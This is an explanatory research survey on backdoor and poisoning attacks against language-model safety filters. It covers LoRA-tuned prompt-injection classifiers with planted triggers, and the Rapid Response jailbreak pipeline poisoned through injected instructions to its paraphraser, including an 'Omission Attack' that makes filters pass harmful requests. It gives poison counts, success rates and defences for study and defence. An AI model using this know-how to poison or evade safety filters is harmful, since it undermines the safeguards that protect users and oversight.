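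## A prompt-injection filter tuned with LoRA on 546 examples

A poisoned example in a prompt is weighed against the good examples each time the filter runs, whereas fine-tuning builds the influence of every example into the model's weights. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured how many poisoned examples it takes to plant a backdoor through fine-tuning, raising the number by one at a time in some ranges. The prompt-injection filter was trained on 546 clean examples, roughly ten times as many as a typical few-shot filter uses. The backdoor had no effect in a single run with 10 poisoned examples added, but it worked more than 90% of the time with 23.

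### How LoRA stores a new rule

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the low-rank correction to a weight matrix W. When a vector x enters the layer, the corrected output is

h = Wx + (α/r) · BAx

A and B come in the opposite order from the earlier formula because x is a column vector here. A reduces x to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a correction to the layer's output. A starts with random values and B with zeros.

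After training, the developer can add the correction to W, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original, or keep it as a separate adapter file. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Files this small are easy to share, and public hubs now host hundreds of thousands of them.

The case r = 1 shows how such a small correction could hold a backdoor. A is then a single row a, B is a single column b, and the correction is b multiplied by the number a · x. Training can produce an a that makes this number large when a certain word is present, and a b that then shifts the layer's output towards "safe". Without the word, a · x is close to zero and the layer works as before. A rank of 16 allows 16 such pairs in every matrix. A real backdoor is probably more complicated, since many layers contribute to the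 verdict.

### Injections copied and relabelled

Lelle tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 1.5B to label prompts as injections or benign. The LoRA adapter had rank 16 and modified seven weight matrices in each of the model's 28 layers. The 546 training examples and 116 test cases came from a public dataset, and 60 of the test cases were injections.

To make the poison, Lelle picked injections at random from the training set, put the same trigger phrase in front of each and added these copies with the label "benign". The originals stayed in the set with their correct labels, so each chosen text appeared under both labels, and the two versions differed only in the trigger. This probably made the trigger easier to learn than it would be from unrelated texts submitted by an outsider. The poison was also easy to recognise, because a reviewer would find obvious attacks marked as benign.

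The imagined attacker trains an adapter and publishes it, so nobody else sees the training data. But the training was ordinary. BadPrompt's attacker used a clean copy of the classifier to search for effective trigger words, whereas Lelle wrote a phrase and added examples. The results are therefore also relevant to an attacker who can only add labelled examples to another developer's training set.

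Training ran for 200 steps with 16 examples in each, which makes 3,200 presentations. With 25 poisoned examples the training set had 571, so each example came up

3,200 / 571 ≈ 5.6 times

and the model saw the trigger about 140 times in all. With 10 poisoned examples it saw the trigger about 58 times. A filter with 50 clean examples and two poisoned ones, trained for as many steps, would see the trigger about 123 times. That doesn't mean two examples would be enough, because the model might memorise two texts it saw that often instead of learning the phrase they share. But it suggests that the length of training matters along with the number of poisoned examples. Lelle didn't vary the length.

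### From no effect to a reliable backdoor

Each of the 60 test injections counts for 1.7 percentage points of the attack success rate. An answer that matched neither label also counted as a successful attack. The table gives averages where there were three runs.

| Poisoned examples | Runs | Attack success | Standard deviation, in points | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.7% | | 95.7% |
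| 5 | 1 | 0% | | 97.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.7% | | 96.6% |
| 15 | 3 | 31% | 8.6 | 94.5% |
| 17 | 3 | 39% | 7.9 | 95.1% |
| 19 | 3 | 56% | 5.5 | 95.4% |
| 20 | 3 | 73% | 17.1 | 96.3% |
| 22 | 3 | 69% | 21.7 | 96.8% |
| 23 | 3 | 92% | 2.4 | 95.7% |
| 24 | 3 | 94% | 6.4 | 95.7% |
| 25 | 1 | 100% | | 95.7% |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | | 94.8% |

The poisoning clearly caused the increase. The clean filter missed five of the 60 injections without the trigger phrase and only one with it, so the phrase alone made the clean filter slightly more likely to flag an attack.

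Accuracy on texts without the trigger varied by about three points across the table, or three to four texts out of 116, and it didn't fall steadily as the number of poisoned examples rose. A developer who checked only this accuracy couldn't have told the filter with 50 poisoned examples from a clean one.

It is less certain where the backdoor begins to work, because Lelle tested no counts between 10 and 15 and ran each count up to 10 only once. The 100% result at 25 also comes from a single run, although the averages at 23 and 24 make it plausible.

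With 18 to 22 poisoned examples, runs with the same count often gave very different results. Lelle concludes that some injections make much better poison than others. That may be right, in which case an attacker who chose them well could use fewer. But the random seed that picked the injections also set the adapter's starting values and the order of the training examples, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

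The paper gives the poison share at 25 examples as 4.2%, but 25 out of 571 is 4.4%, so the counts are more reliable than the percentages. Because Lelle used the same 546 clean examples throughout, the experiment can't show whether 25 poisoned examples would be enough in a set of 5,000. However, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number needed stayed nearly constant in far larger training sets.

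### Fewer poisoned examples for a larger model

Lelle repeated the experiment on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with the same data, trigger and training settings. The figures for this model are averages of three runs.

| Poisoned examples | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Qwen 7B | 6% | 26% | 66% | 85% | 96% |
| Attack success, Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 0% | not tested | 1.7% | 31% |

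The backdoor reached a 50% success rate between five and seven poisoned examples, compared with about 19 on the smaller model. With five, the three runs had success rates of 3%, 15% and 58%. The single runs on the smaller model may therefore be unreliable, since one run with few poisoned examples can easily miss a backdoor that another would have produced.

The larger model's ability to learn from few examples evidently mattered more here than its prior knowledge of what an attack looks like. Its accuracy without the trigger was also slightly higher, at 97% to 98%. A developer who picks a larger model to need fewer labels may therefore also make the filter easier to poison. The evidence covers only two sizes of one model family, both trained with the same learning rate, which may have suited one size better than the other.

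Results on a different model family were less consistent. With 25 poisoned examples, three runs on Llama 3.2 1B averaged a 71% success rate. One run reached only about 30%, while the other two mostly scored between 70% and 97%, depending on the evaluation. The clean versions let through about 1% of injections containing the trigger.

The choice of trigger also mattered. On Qwen 1.5B, Lelle tried a second phrase that was about twice as long as the first and made mostly of common words. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 67%, 82% and 90% of the time in three runs. An attacker can't assume that the number of examples that worked for one phrase will be enough for another.

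### Other phrases that activate the backdoor

The first trigger was a short citation of a technical standard. Lelle put 42 different phrases in front of the test injections to find out what else the poisoned filters responded to. The table shows average success rates with 25 poisoned examples. The Llama averages include only the two runs in which the backdoor worked well.

| Phrase before the injection | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B |
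|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 90% and 97% |
| Other citations from the same series of standards | 92% | 21% and 26% |
| Similar citations from other organisations | 20% | 43% and 48% |
| Unrelated rare phrases | 3% | 19% and 22% |

Qwen had apparently learned to respond to one rare word that all citations from the series contain. Removing the section number or changing the capitalization hardly weakened the effect. Llama had learned from the same data to respond to the trigger's first word, a common word. Phrases beginning with the same letters succeeded 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for other phrases. Even a nonsense phrase worked if its first few letters matched.

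Blocking the exact trigger is therefore a poor defense, since an attacker can use a related phrase instead. On Llama, an injection that happened to begin with that word would also usually get through, even if the person who wrote it knew nothing about the backdoor.

This wider response developed gradually on Qwen. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and related citations 26%. With 50, the rates were 100% and 96%.

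The second trigger behaved differently. Close variants of it succeeded 58% to 70% of the time on average, but no other group of phrases exceeded 3%. Lelle suggests that the model can use a rare word as a shortcut but has to learn a longer combination when the trigger is a phrase of common words. Two triggers are too few to test that explanation. The differences also matter for one of Lelle's two detectors, which works by trying out many phrases.

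To find where the backdoor was stored, Lelle ran a poisoned filter on 30 injections with the trigger and replaced some of its internal values with those of a clean filter. The poisoned filter initially let 73% of the injections through. Replacing the output of one type of matrix in the feed-forward part of layers 18 to 21, which processes each word's vector separately, reduced this to 3%. Replacing the output of an attention matrix never brought the rate below 47%. This resembles the finding that a wrong example in a prompt outweighs the correct ones only in a model's late layers, although this test compared only one poisoned filter with one clean one.

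The initial 73% is hard to reconcile with the 100% in the main results. Lelle attributes the difference to the smaller test and to chance. But if this was the same filter and the 30 injections came from the 60 that had all passed, they should have passed again. The two evaluations probably differed in some other way. The three-run averages at 23 and 24 poisoned examples are more reliable.

### What a lower rank changes

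Lelle also trained Qwen 1.5B filters at ranks 8 and 32 with 25 poisoned examples. The attack succeeded 53% of the time at rank 8, with little difference between three runs, and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy without the trigger was between 95% and 96% at all three ranks.

The gain was modest, however. At rank 8, 25 poisoned examples achieved about the same success rate as 19 did at rank 16, so the attacker needed roughly six more. Lelle kept α at 16, so halving the rank also doubled the multiplier α/r, which should if anything have helped the rank-8 adapter learn the trigger. The difference might have been slightly larger if α/r had been held constant.

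*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness Against Training-Time Attacks?* offers a theory of why rank matters. It compares LoRA with full tuning, in which all of the model's weights can change. The theory uses the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how much a training step on one text changes the model's output on another:

K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′)

Here F is the model's output, and ∇F is the list of rates at which the output changes with each trained parameter. If K is large for a poisoned example and a new post, training on the example strongly affects the verdict on the post. In extremely wide networks K stays constant during training, so the researchers could calculate it from the parameters' starting values.

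Suppose the developer tunes a single layer, and the two texts reach it as vectors u and v. Full tuning adds u · v to K, while LoRA adds (Au) · (Av), because the matrix B starts at zero and can learn only from the r numbers that A outputs. If A maps a difference between two texts to zero, that difference has no effect. In a layer with 1,536 inputs, as in Qwen 1.5B, a rank-16 adapter keeps 16 of the 1,536 independent directions. The usual starting values of A also reduce the effect in those 16 directions to about a third.

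The researchers expected LoRA to resist backdoors better than full tuning does but to suffer more from random label flips, because its low rank leaves fewer directions in which gradients can differ. A backdoor works best when the model can learn the trigger without changing how it classifies ordinary texts. The gradients of a text with and without the trigger should therefore point in unrelated directions, which is harder at low rank. A random flip does most damage when its gradient lies along the same line as those of genuine examples, because it then distorts the general rule, and this overlap is more likely when there are fewer directions.

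The researchers proved only that LoRA's kernel is smaller. Their argument from this result to particular attacks is informal, and it doesn't give the number of poisoned examples that a filter can tolerate. The kernel also doesn't stay exactly constant in a real model, because A changes during training. A higher learning rate can partly offset the weaker effect of each example, and in the researchers' experiments, low-rank LoRA had a learning rate ten times that of full tuning.

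### Backdoors and random flips in practice

Their main experiments, on BERT-large, agreed with both predictions. They used public language tasks and LoRA at rank 8, and ran each experiment five times. When they flipped labels at random, LoRA lost more accuracy than full tuning did. The gap was small on SST-2's film reviews and larger on two tasks that compare pairs of texts, and it widened as they flipped more labels. When they planted a backdoor with a fixed trigger and false labels, the LoRA classifiers did up to 30% better than fully tuned ones on texts containing the trigger, though there was little difference on a grammar task.

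On the film reviews, across ranks from 4 to 512, random flips did clearly more damage below rank 16, while backdoors became more effective as the rank rose. The backdoor result is consistent with the one on Qwen. To protect against backdoors, the researchers recommend the lowest rank that still gives good performance. Following this advice makes a filter more vulnerable to careless or hostile labelling, so it is a poor choice if labellers are the more likely source of trouble.

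Another prediction held only in part. Smaller starting values in A made backdoors less effective but barely changed the effect of random flips. The researchers suspect this is because the kernel changes during training.

LoRA's advantage also depended on the kind of backdoor. When the trigger was a style of writing, the classifiers' accuracy under attack was 86% with LoRA and 75% with full tuning. When the trigger was in the instruction, accuracy was 53% with LoRA and 51% with full tuning, and both kinds of classifier gave nearly every text the attacker's label. On Llama 3.2 3B, with 2% of the training set poisoned, the advantage was small for all three attacks tested. BadNets, for instance, succeeded 85% of the time with LoRA and 91% with full tuning. The attacks in that test aimed to make a chatbot answer harmful requests, so the figures may not apply to a filter.

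Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, found a much larger difference. They used clean-label poison on film reviews and tuned an OPT model in both ways:

| Attack | Full tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99% | 16% |
| A fixed sentence as the trigger | 100% | 78% |
| Sentence structure as the trigger | 99% | 81% |
| ProAttack | 100% | 38% |

BadNets came close to 100% success with full tuning after 250 poisoned examples, but with LoRA it reached only 55% after 1,500. It seems odd that Lelle needed no more than 25.

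The labels probably explain part of the difference. In a clean-label attack, the rest of the text already supports the label, so the model can learn to predict it with little reliance on the trigger. Only the trigger could explain the labels on the relabelled injections. When Zhao and colleagues used false labels too, the success rate with LoRA was 61% on film reviews and 89% on customer reviews. The underlying model also mattered. ProAttack succeeded 38% of the time on OPT with LoRA, but 87% on LLaMA. LoRA seems to weaken many backdoors, particularly clean-label ones, but a developer can't predict by how much without testing the model in question.

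### Room to memorise a small training set

Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, makes the opposite prediction about random flips. On this account LoRA should resist them, because a low-rank correction doesn't have enough capacity to memorise many false labels. A correction of rank r to a matrix with d rows and k columns has

r(d + k − r)

free values. Once the number of examples exceeds this, there are some ways of labelling them that the correction cannot fit.

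This limit is too high to protect a small filter. For a single 1,536 by 1,536 matrix at rank 16, the formula gives 16 × 3,056 = 48,896, about 86 times the 571 examples in the poisoned training set, and the adapters on Qwen 1.5B adjusted 196 matrices. A shortage of capacity in this sense can't explain why the backdoor was weaker at rank 8. Even at rank 1 the formula gives 3,071 for one matrix, so a developer with a few dozen examples can't choose a rank low enough for the limit to matter.

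Steele also argues that training fits the common pattern first and the false labels later, so stopping early should help. This assumes that mislabelled examples pull the model in unrelated directions, which is reasonable for honest mistakes. Poisoned examples that share a trigger pull in the same direction, so the model may learn them much sooner. Stopping early might still weaken a backdoor by reducing how often the model is trained on the trigger, but it also gives the filter less time to learn from good examples.

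LoRA's limited capacity is a disadvantage when the base model already contains a backdoor. In one test on a tampered LLaMA model, *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that full fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate to 14%, while the rate stayed close to 100% with LoRA or soft prompts.

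## Rapid Response and the poisoning of multiplied examples

Lelle's poisoned examples went into the training set as the attacker wrote them. Some developers instead have a language model write variants of each example and train the filter on those. This lets them build a filter from very few real cases, but one poisoned case can corrupt several training examples. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used 18 poisoned submissions to attack a filter trained this way. Those submissions produced about 1% of its training set. One kind of poison made the filter flag nearly every harmless question about law, and another made it pass more than nine in ten harmful requests that contained a trigger.

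### How Rapid Response works

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a chatbot to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. No known defence stops every jailbreak, so *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking each new kind soon after someone first uses it. The developer finds a successful jailbreak, for instance by checking the chatbot's answers afterwards. A language model then writes many variants that use the same trick to ask for other harmful things, a step the researchers call proliferation. The developer retrains the filter on these variants together with harmless chats.

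The researchers tested this on six kinds of jailbreak and three chatbots, with Meta's Llama Guard 2 screening the prompts. For each kind, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model made 1,000 attempts to write a variant. They compared five ways of using the results: retraining the filter, training a simple classifier on the prompts' vectors, putting the five most similar jailbreaks into the filter's prompt, writing text-matching rules, and adding protective wording to the user's prompt.

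Retraining the filter worked best. It cut the jailbreak success rate, with one real example of each kind, more than 240-fold on new ones of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on altered versions, such as the same trick with a different cipher. Refusals of ordinary chats rose only slightly. Text-matching rules also did well on the original kinds but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones.

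Much of the improvement came from the variety that the variants added, not just from the larger number of examples. When the researchers repeated the real examples until the training set was just as large, 12% of jailbreaks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% when they made 1,000 attempts at variants of each kind. The filter is few-shot in the sense that people had to find only six real jailbreaks.

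These results date from 2024, and the chatbots tested are now old. Peng and colleagues also named two limits that still apply. Blocking a jailbreak after its first use is too late if a single harmful answer can do serious damage. And an attacker who knows how the method works might design attacks around it.

### Where developers use it

Huang and colleagues describe Rapid Response as part of the safeguards on Anthropic's chatbots. Anthropic is slightly more cautious in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which says the company "can use" proliferation to update the filters that block help with weapons of mass destruction. It tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break earlier filters. Training the filter on variants of the older half reduced the success rate on the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new filter took 30 to 40 minutes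 and evaluating it another one to two hours, although putting it into service could take days.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists proliferation as one way to strengthen the filters on Claude Opus 4, the company's newest model at the time. It also describes a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers to report jailbreaks. An outsider could therefore supply an example that the company then multiplies.

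A more recent case shows how quickly a single report can change a filter. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity filter on Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company took about two weeks to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also invited security researchers to submit further jailbreaks. The announcement doesn't mention proliferation, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic used it.

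OpenAI has described a "rapid response loop" for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent. The attacks that prompted its announced update came from the company's own automated testing, which gives outsiders less opportunity to insert poisoned examples than a public submission programme does.

### What the attacker controls

Huang and colleagues gave their attacker less control than most poisoning studies do. The attacker can submit jailbreaks but has no control over the safe examples. The attacker also can't change any labels, because every submission gets the label "unsafe". Each submission must still work as a jailbreak, or the developer would discard it.

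The training set had 6,000 examples. Half were harmless chats from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The other half were variants of three kinds of jailbreak: PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works; Crescendo, which leads up to the request over several turns; and Cipher, which encodes it. For each kind, a version of Google's Gemini wrote 1,000 variants of 300 submissions, so each submission produced on average

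1,000 / 300 ≈ 3.33 training examples.

The attacker needed 60 / 3.33 = 18 submissions to poison 1% of the set, or 60 examples. These made up 6% of the submissions of one kind and 2% of all 900. They produced between 54 and 72 examples, depending on how often the developer's software happened to pick them. The true poison share was somewhat lower than 1%, because the attack on the model that writes the variants sometimes failed.

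Huang and colleagues write that one submission can grow into hundreds of poisoned examples, but in their experiments it grew into three or four. Hundreds would be possible in the original Rapid Response setting, where the developer has one real jailbreak of each of six kinds and asks for 1,000 variants of each. If one of the six jailbreaks were poisoned and the attack always worked, a sixth of the unsafe examples would be poisoned, so multiplication is most dangerous when the developer has the fewest real examples.

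The attacker gains more from choosing what the new examples contain than from their number, because multiplying every submission equally leaves the attacker's share of the unsafe examples unchanged. The attacker chooses the content through prompt injection. The submission includes instructions for the model that writes the variants, which make it output texts of the attacker's choosing instead. The developer's software then labels these harmless texts "unsafe". This has the same effect as a label flip, even though the attacker never changed a label and the original submission really was a jailbreak.

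The injection is essential. In one set of tests, the researchers tried to make the filter flag any mention of a particular chatbot. With injection, the filter flagged well over 90% of harmless questions that mentioned the chatbot. When they put the chatbot's name into the jailbreaks without injection, it flagged only 6% to 9.5% of them.

Poison doesn't usually survive this well when a model generates training data. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned language models with existing methods and then had them answer ordinary queries to produce data for a second model. Less than 0.1% of the answers contained the poisoned content, probably because a poisoned model misbehaves only on certain subjects, and at most 0.24% of queries in the collections they examined touched on those subjects. An attack they designed to spread did get through. In Rapid Response,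 the attacker doesn't need the model to have learned anything bad, because the attacker's submission is the query.

### Harmless texts flagged as unsafe

Huang and colleagues' simpler attack makes the filter produce false positives. The attacker fills the poisoned examples with harmless texts that share some feature, and the filter learns to treat that feature as a sign of harm. Suppose 20 of the 3,000 safe chats are about law. Sixty harmless law questions labeled "unsafe" would outnumber them three to one. The other 2,980 safe chats would offer little protection because they are about unrelated subjects.

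The main experiments used Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from Meta, tuned with LoRA. The first experiments dealt with the format of a text. The poison consisted of questions from MMLU, a large public test covering many subjects, rewritten in one of five formats, including JSON, HTML and YAML, which are commonly used for data, web pages and settings files. The table gives the false positive rate with about 1% poison. GPQA is a separate set of difficult science questions that the attacker didn't use.

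| Format the attacker chose | MMLU questions in that format | GPQA questions in that format | MMLU questions in the worst-affected other format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 91% | 85% | 2% |
| Multiple choice | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| JSON | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| HTML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| YAML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |

Without poison, the filter flagged almost none of these questions. The GPQA results suggest that the poisoned filter had learned to react to the format rather than to the particular questions in the poison.

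The attack also worked on academic subjects, though less evenly. The poisoned filters flagged 98% of questions on professional law, 96% on econometrics, 75% on international law, 73% on machine learning and 47% on high-school biology. They flagged an average of 4.7% of questions on subjects the attacker hadn't chosen. The poison aimed at econometrics was an exception, because it also led the filter to flag many questions in related fields such as machine learning.

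When the attacker targeted ChatGPT, the filter flagged 95% of harmless questions about it in one set of results and 98% in another. In the first set, the filter flagged fewer than 12% of questions about the rival chatbots Claude and Gemini. In the second, it flagged 19% of those about Claude. This spillover to other chatbots depended heavily on the setup. With a smaller training batch size, poison aimed at Gemini also led the filter to flag 47% of questions about Claude and 56% of those about ChatGPT. A language model wrote the test questions, and many would have made equal sense with another chatbot's name, so there might be less spillover with real users' questions.

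The attack's effect on everyday chats in general is less clear. In their summary, Huang and colleagues report a false positive rate of up to 88% with 1% poison, but their chart of four collections of ordinary requests shows 39% to 50% with 5% poison, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% for a clean filter. The chart's figures seem the safer guide. At 5%, the attacker needs 90 poisoned submissions, and the poisoned examples compete with thousands of similar, correctly labeled chats. A narrower attack on programming tasks reached 100% and left ordinary chats unaffected.

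False positives can make a filter unusable. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. It also showed that an attacker could stop a victim from receiving particular emails. Poisoning a chatbot's filter could similarly block requests from a competitor's customers, or from everyone who works in a certain field. If the owner responds by making the filter less strict in general, more harmful requests will get through.

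Owners may not suspect an attack, because updates often cause false positives anyway. In Anthropic's 2025 test of proliferation, the filter flagged 17.9% of GPQA's biology questions before the update and 21.5% after it, with no attacker involved. The filter that Anthropic retrained in June 2026 also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that it widened this margin for Fable 5. It has since retrained its biology filter to allow more harmless questions. A rise of a few points after an update would therefore look normal. A jump from zero to 98% on one subject would look suspicious, but the owner would see it only by testing that subject separately.

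### Harmful texts passed as safe

An attacker who can only add unsafe examples can still teach a filter to pass harmful texts. Huang and colleagues found a way to do this by choosing what the unsafe examples leave out, and called it the Omission Attack. The result is counterintuitive because more examples of harm might be expected to make the filter stricter.

Suppose many of the safe chats ask for slow cooker recipes. The attacker gets similar requests into the unsafe class, but with every mention of a slow cooker removed. The filter now trains on two groups of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. It can't tell them apart by how harmful they are, because both are harmless. The only consistent difference is the mention of a slow cooker, so the filter learns to treat that as a sign that a text is safe.

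Suppose the filter gives each text a score and flags any text that scores above zero. Recipe requests of this kind score b without a slow cooker, and mentioning one adds w. The filter fits the poisoned examples only if b is positive, and the genuine safe ones only if b + w is negative, so w must be negative and larger in size than b. If a harmful request scores h, mentioning a slow cooker changes its score to h + w. With b = 2, w = −6 and h = 5, the score falls from 5 to −1, and the filter passes the request.

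In a clean training set, the slow cooker would also appear only in safe texts, but the filter wouldn't need to rely on it because harmful content already separates the two classes. The poison works by adding examples in which harmful content doesn't predict the label. The filter should therefore also wrongly flag some recipe requests that don't mention a slow cooker, which would give an observant owner a clue.

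The Omission Attack reverses a much older one. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) studied attackers who supply the malicious examples from which a system learns to recognise spam or computer worms. In one attack it describes, the attacker puts the same irrelevant features into every malicious example, so that the system learns to require them, and later evades detection by leaving them out. The Omission Attack instead gets through by including a feature.

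Huang and colleagues tested three concepts. The first was a kind of request common in ordinary chats. With about 1% poison, the filter passed 96% of 100 plainly harmful requests when they included a phrase expressing the concept. It passed 98% when they included a different phrase for the same concept that never appeared in training. Blocking the attacker's exact wording would therefore be a poor defence, as it was against Lelle's first trigger.

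The second concept was an instruction about writing style, which appeared only eight times in the safe chats. The filter passed 73% of harmful requests that contained a short version of the instruction and 98% of those that contained a longer paraphrase. The instruction had less effect on jailbreaks. The short version got 22% to 66% of PAIR and Crescendo jailbreaks past the filter but no Cipher ones, while the longer paraphrase got 41% to 67% of each of the three kinds past it.

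The third concept was references to a well-known work of fiction. When text contained such references, the poisoned filter passed 87% of harmful requests and 55% of PAIR jailbreaks, while a clean filter passed 6% and 0%, so the references themselves explain very little of the effect. When the researchers inserted names from the fiction without connecting them to the rest of the text, the poisoned filter passed only 15% of PAIR jailbreaks and the clean one passed 5%. This suggests that the poisoned filter learned to recognize something closer to a subject than a list of words.

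The recipe example doesn't fully explain this third result. At most three of the safe chats mentioned the work of fiction, so the filter had very little to compare the poison with. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model already associated the concept with harmless text from its pretraining, and that the poison strengthened the association. That is plausible, since the work and discussions of it are common online, but it remains a hypothesis.

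They also looked inside the filter poisoned with the first concept. At each layer, they averaged the activations for unsafe texts and subtracted the average for safe ones:

r = mean(unsafe) − mean(safe)

They then measured how far the activations for a new text pointed along r, which indicates whether the filter represents the text as unsafe. In the early and middle layers, harmful and harmless texts looked alike. From about layer 30, harmful requests with the trigger moved towards the safe side, while the same requests with random text of equal length stayed on the unsafe side. The poison had therefore changed how the later layers represent harm, and the added length alone didn't explain the effect.

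An ordinary test would probably miss the backdoor, because the researchers trained every filter, including the poisoned ones, until it reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out jailbreaks of every kind. The trigger worked even on jailbreaks from that same round of training.

### Poison without multiplication

To test whether the backdoor depends on multiplying the examples, Huang and colleagues put texts with the first concept removed directly into the training set, again at a poison share of 1%. A dishonest employee could do this, as could anyone else able to write to the unsafe half of the data.

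The backdoor still worked in directly poisoned filters. They passed 94% to 100% of jailbreaks containing the trigger, more than the filters poisoned through Rapid Response did. This makes sense, because every poisoned text arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it and no injection can fail. It is harder to explain why they passed only 62% to 63% of plainly harmful requests, when the filters poisoned through Rapid Response passed 96% to 98%.

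Direct poisoning also planted the backdoor in Prompt Guard 2, a Meta filter with 86 million parameters, about 1/140 the size of Llama Guard 4. The attack therefore doesn't depend on a large model's ability to learn from few examples. However, Meta made both filters, and Huang and colleagues point out that other designs may respond differently.

Another version of the attack on Rapid Response hid the poison in Cipher jailbreaks instead of PAIR ones. With the original phrase, the filter passed 91% of harmful requests and 74% of PAIR jailbreaks. With the paraphrase, it passed 89% of harmful requests but only 18% of Crescendo jailbreaks. The attack seems dependable on plain requests, but its success on jailbreaks varies a lot with the kind of jailbreak and the wording of the phrase.

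These comparisons suggest that multiplication matters mainly as a way to get such texts into the unsafe half of the training set. Once about 60 are there, how they got there matters less. A developer who never uses Rapid Response but accepts unsafe examples from outsiders has a related problem, although without injection an outsider would have to persuade someone to label a harmless text as unsafe.

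### Screening submissions and hardening the paraphraser

The developer's usual check on submissions gives no protection, because the poisoned submissions are real jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each submission was harmful and whether it served its original goal. It judged 97% of the poisoned submissions harmful, compared with 90% of the clean ones, and the two groups did about equally well on the second question.

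A check for injected instructions did much better. A small Gemini model inspected each submission before the variants were written, and it missed 10.3% of poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. At that rate, about two of 18 poisoned submissions would get through and produce around six training examples, or 0.1% of the set. Nobody tested whether six would be enough to poison Llama Guard 4. In Lelle's experiments, seven were sometimes enough to poison a 7-billion-parameter model, but the training set was far smaller.

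An attacker could also compensate by sending more poisoned submissions. At the average miss rate, it would take about 175 to get 18 past the screen, and that many similar submissions might attract attention. But the miss rate varied with the attack. The screen missed 24% of the submissions designed to block programming tasks, so 75 of those would be enough.

Discarding 3.8% of honest submissions does little harm when there are 300 of each kind. It could do much more harm when the developer has only one example of a new jailbreak, because losing it would leave the filter vulnerable to every jailbreak of that kind. Removing the injected instructions and keeping the rest would avoid this, but it didn't work reliably. The cleaning step deleted everything in 35% of the poisoned submissions that the screen caught, and it left traces of the injection in 56%.

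The other defence replaces the model that writes the variants. Meta SecAlign 70B is a Llama model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. When Huang and colleagues used it in place of Gemini, the poisoned filter's false positive rate on professional law fell from 98% to 0%. They tested it against only this attack. The Omission Attack reaches the training set through the same kind of injection, so the replacement would probably help against it too.

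Switching models might make the variants less useful. Huang and colleagues expect a specialised paraphraser to do worse than a leading general model. The loss could be modest, since Peng and colleagues got their main results with a Llama model of the same size. When they compared models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, about 40% fewer jailbreaks succeeded with the strongest model than with the weakest, and the improvement between them wasn't steady.

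Another option is to check whether each variant is actually harmful. Both attacks put harmless texts into the unsafe class, so a model doing this check should catch much of the poison, as should a person reading a sample. Huang and colleagues mention filtering the variants but don't report testing it. They warn that a strict filter could also remove the unusual examples that make proliferation valuable. They also doubt that adding more safe chats would help, because their attack on everyday requests succeeded even though the poison came from the same collection as the safe half of the training set.

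Huang and colleagues also expect attackers to do better than their experiments suggest, because they used fixed, handwritten injections that they didn't adapt to either defence. Other researchers have since broken SecAlign and several detectors with attacks that adjust to the defence, and Huang and colleagues believe that automated searches will eventually find an injection that works on any model used to write variants. The 0% was therefore measured against one fixed attack and doesn't guarantee the same result against others. However, an attacker targeting a real company usually wouldn't know which model writes the variants or what instructions it receives, and would learn whether the poison had worked only after the company released its next filter.

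## Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

Huang and colleagues measured their poison as 1% of a training set, while Lelle counted poisoned examples. If an attack's success depends on the share, a developer who doubles the clean data forces the attacker to double the poison, but if it depends on the number, extra clean data gives no protection. For backdoors in large training sets, the number usually predicts success much better, though there are exceptions. The smallest training sets in the main experiments have 1,000 examples, far more than a few-shot filter's.

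### 250 documents in pretraining

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. As is usual, they trained larger models on proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. A poisoned model would then write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

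The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The threshold could be anywhere between those numbers, since none in between were tested. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell more than twentyfold with little effect on the attack.

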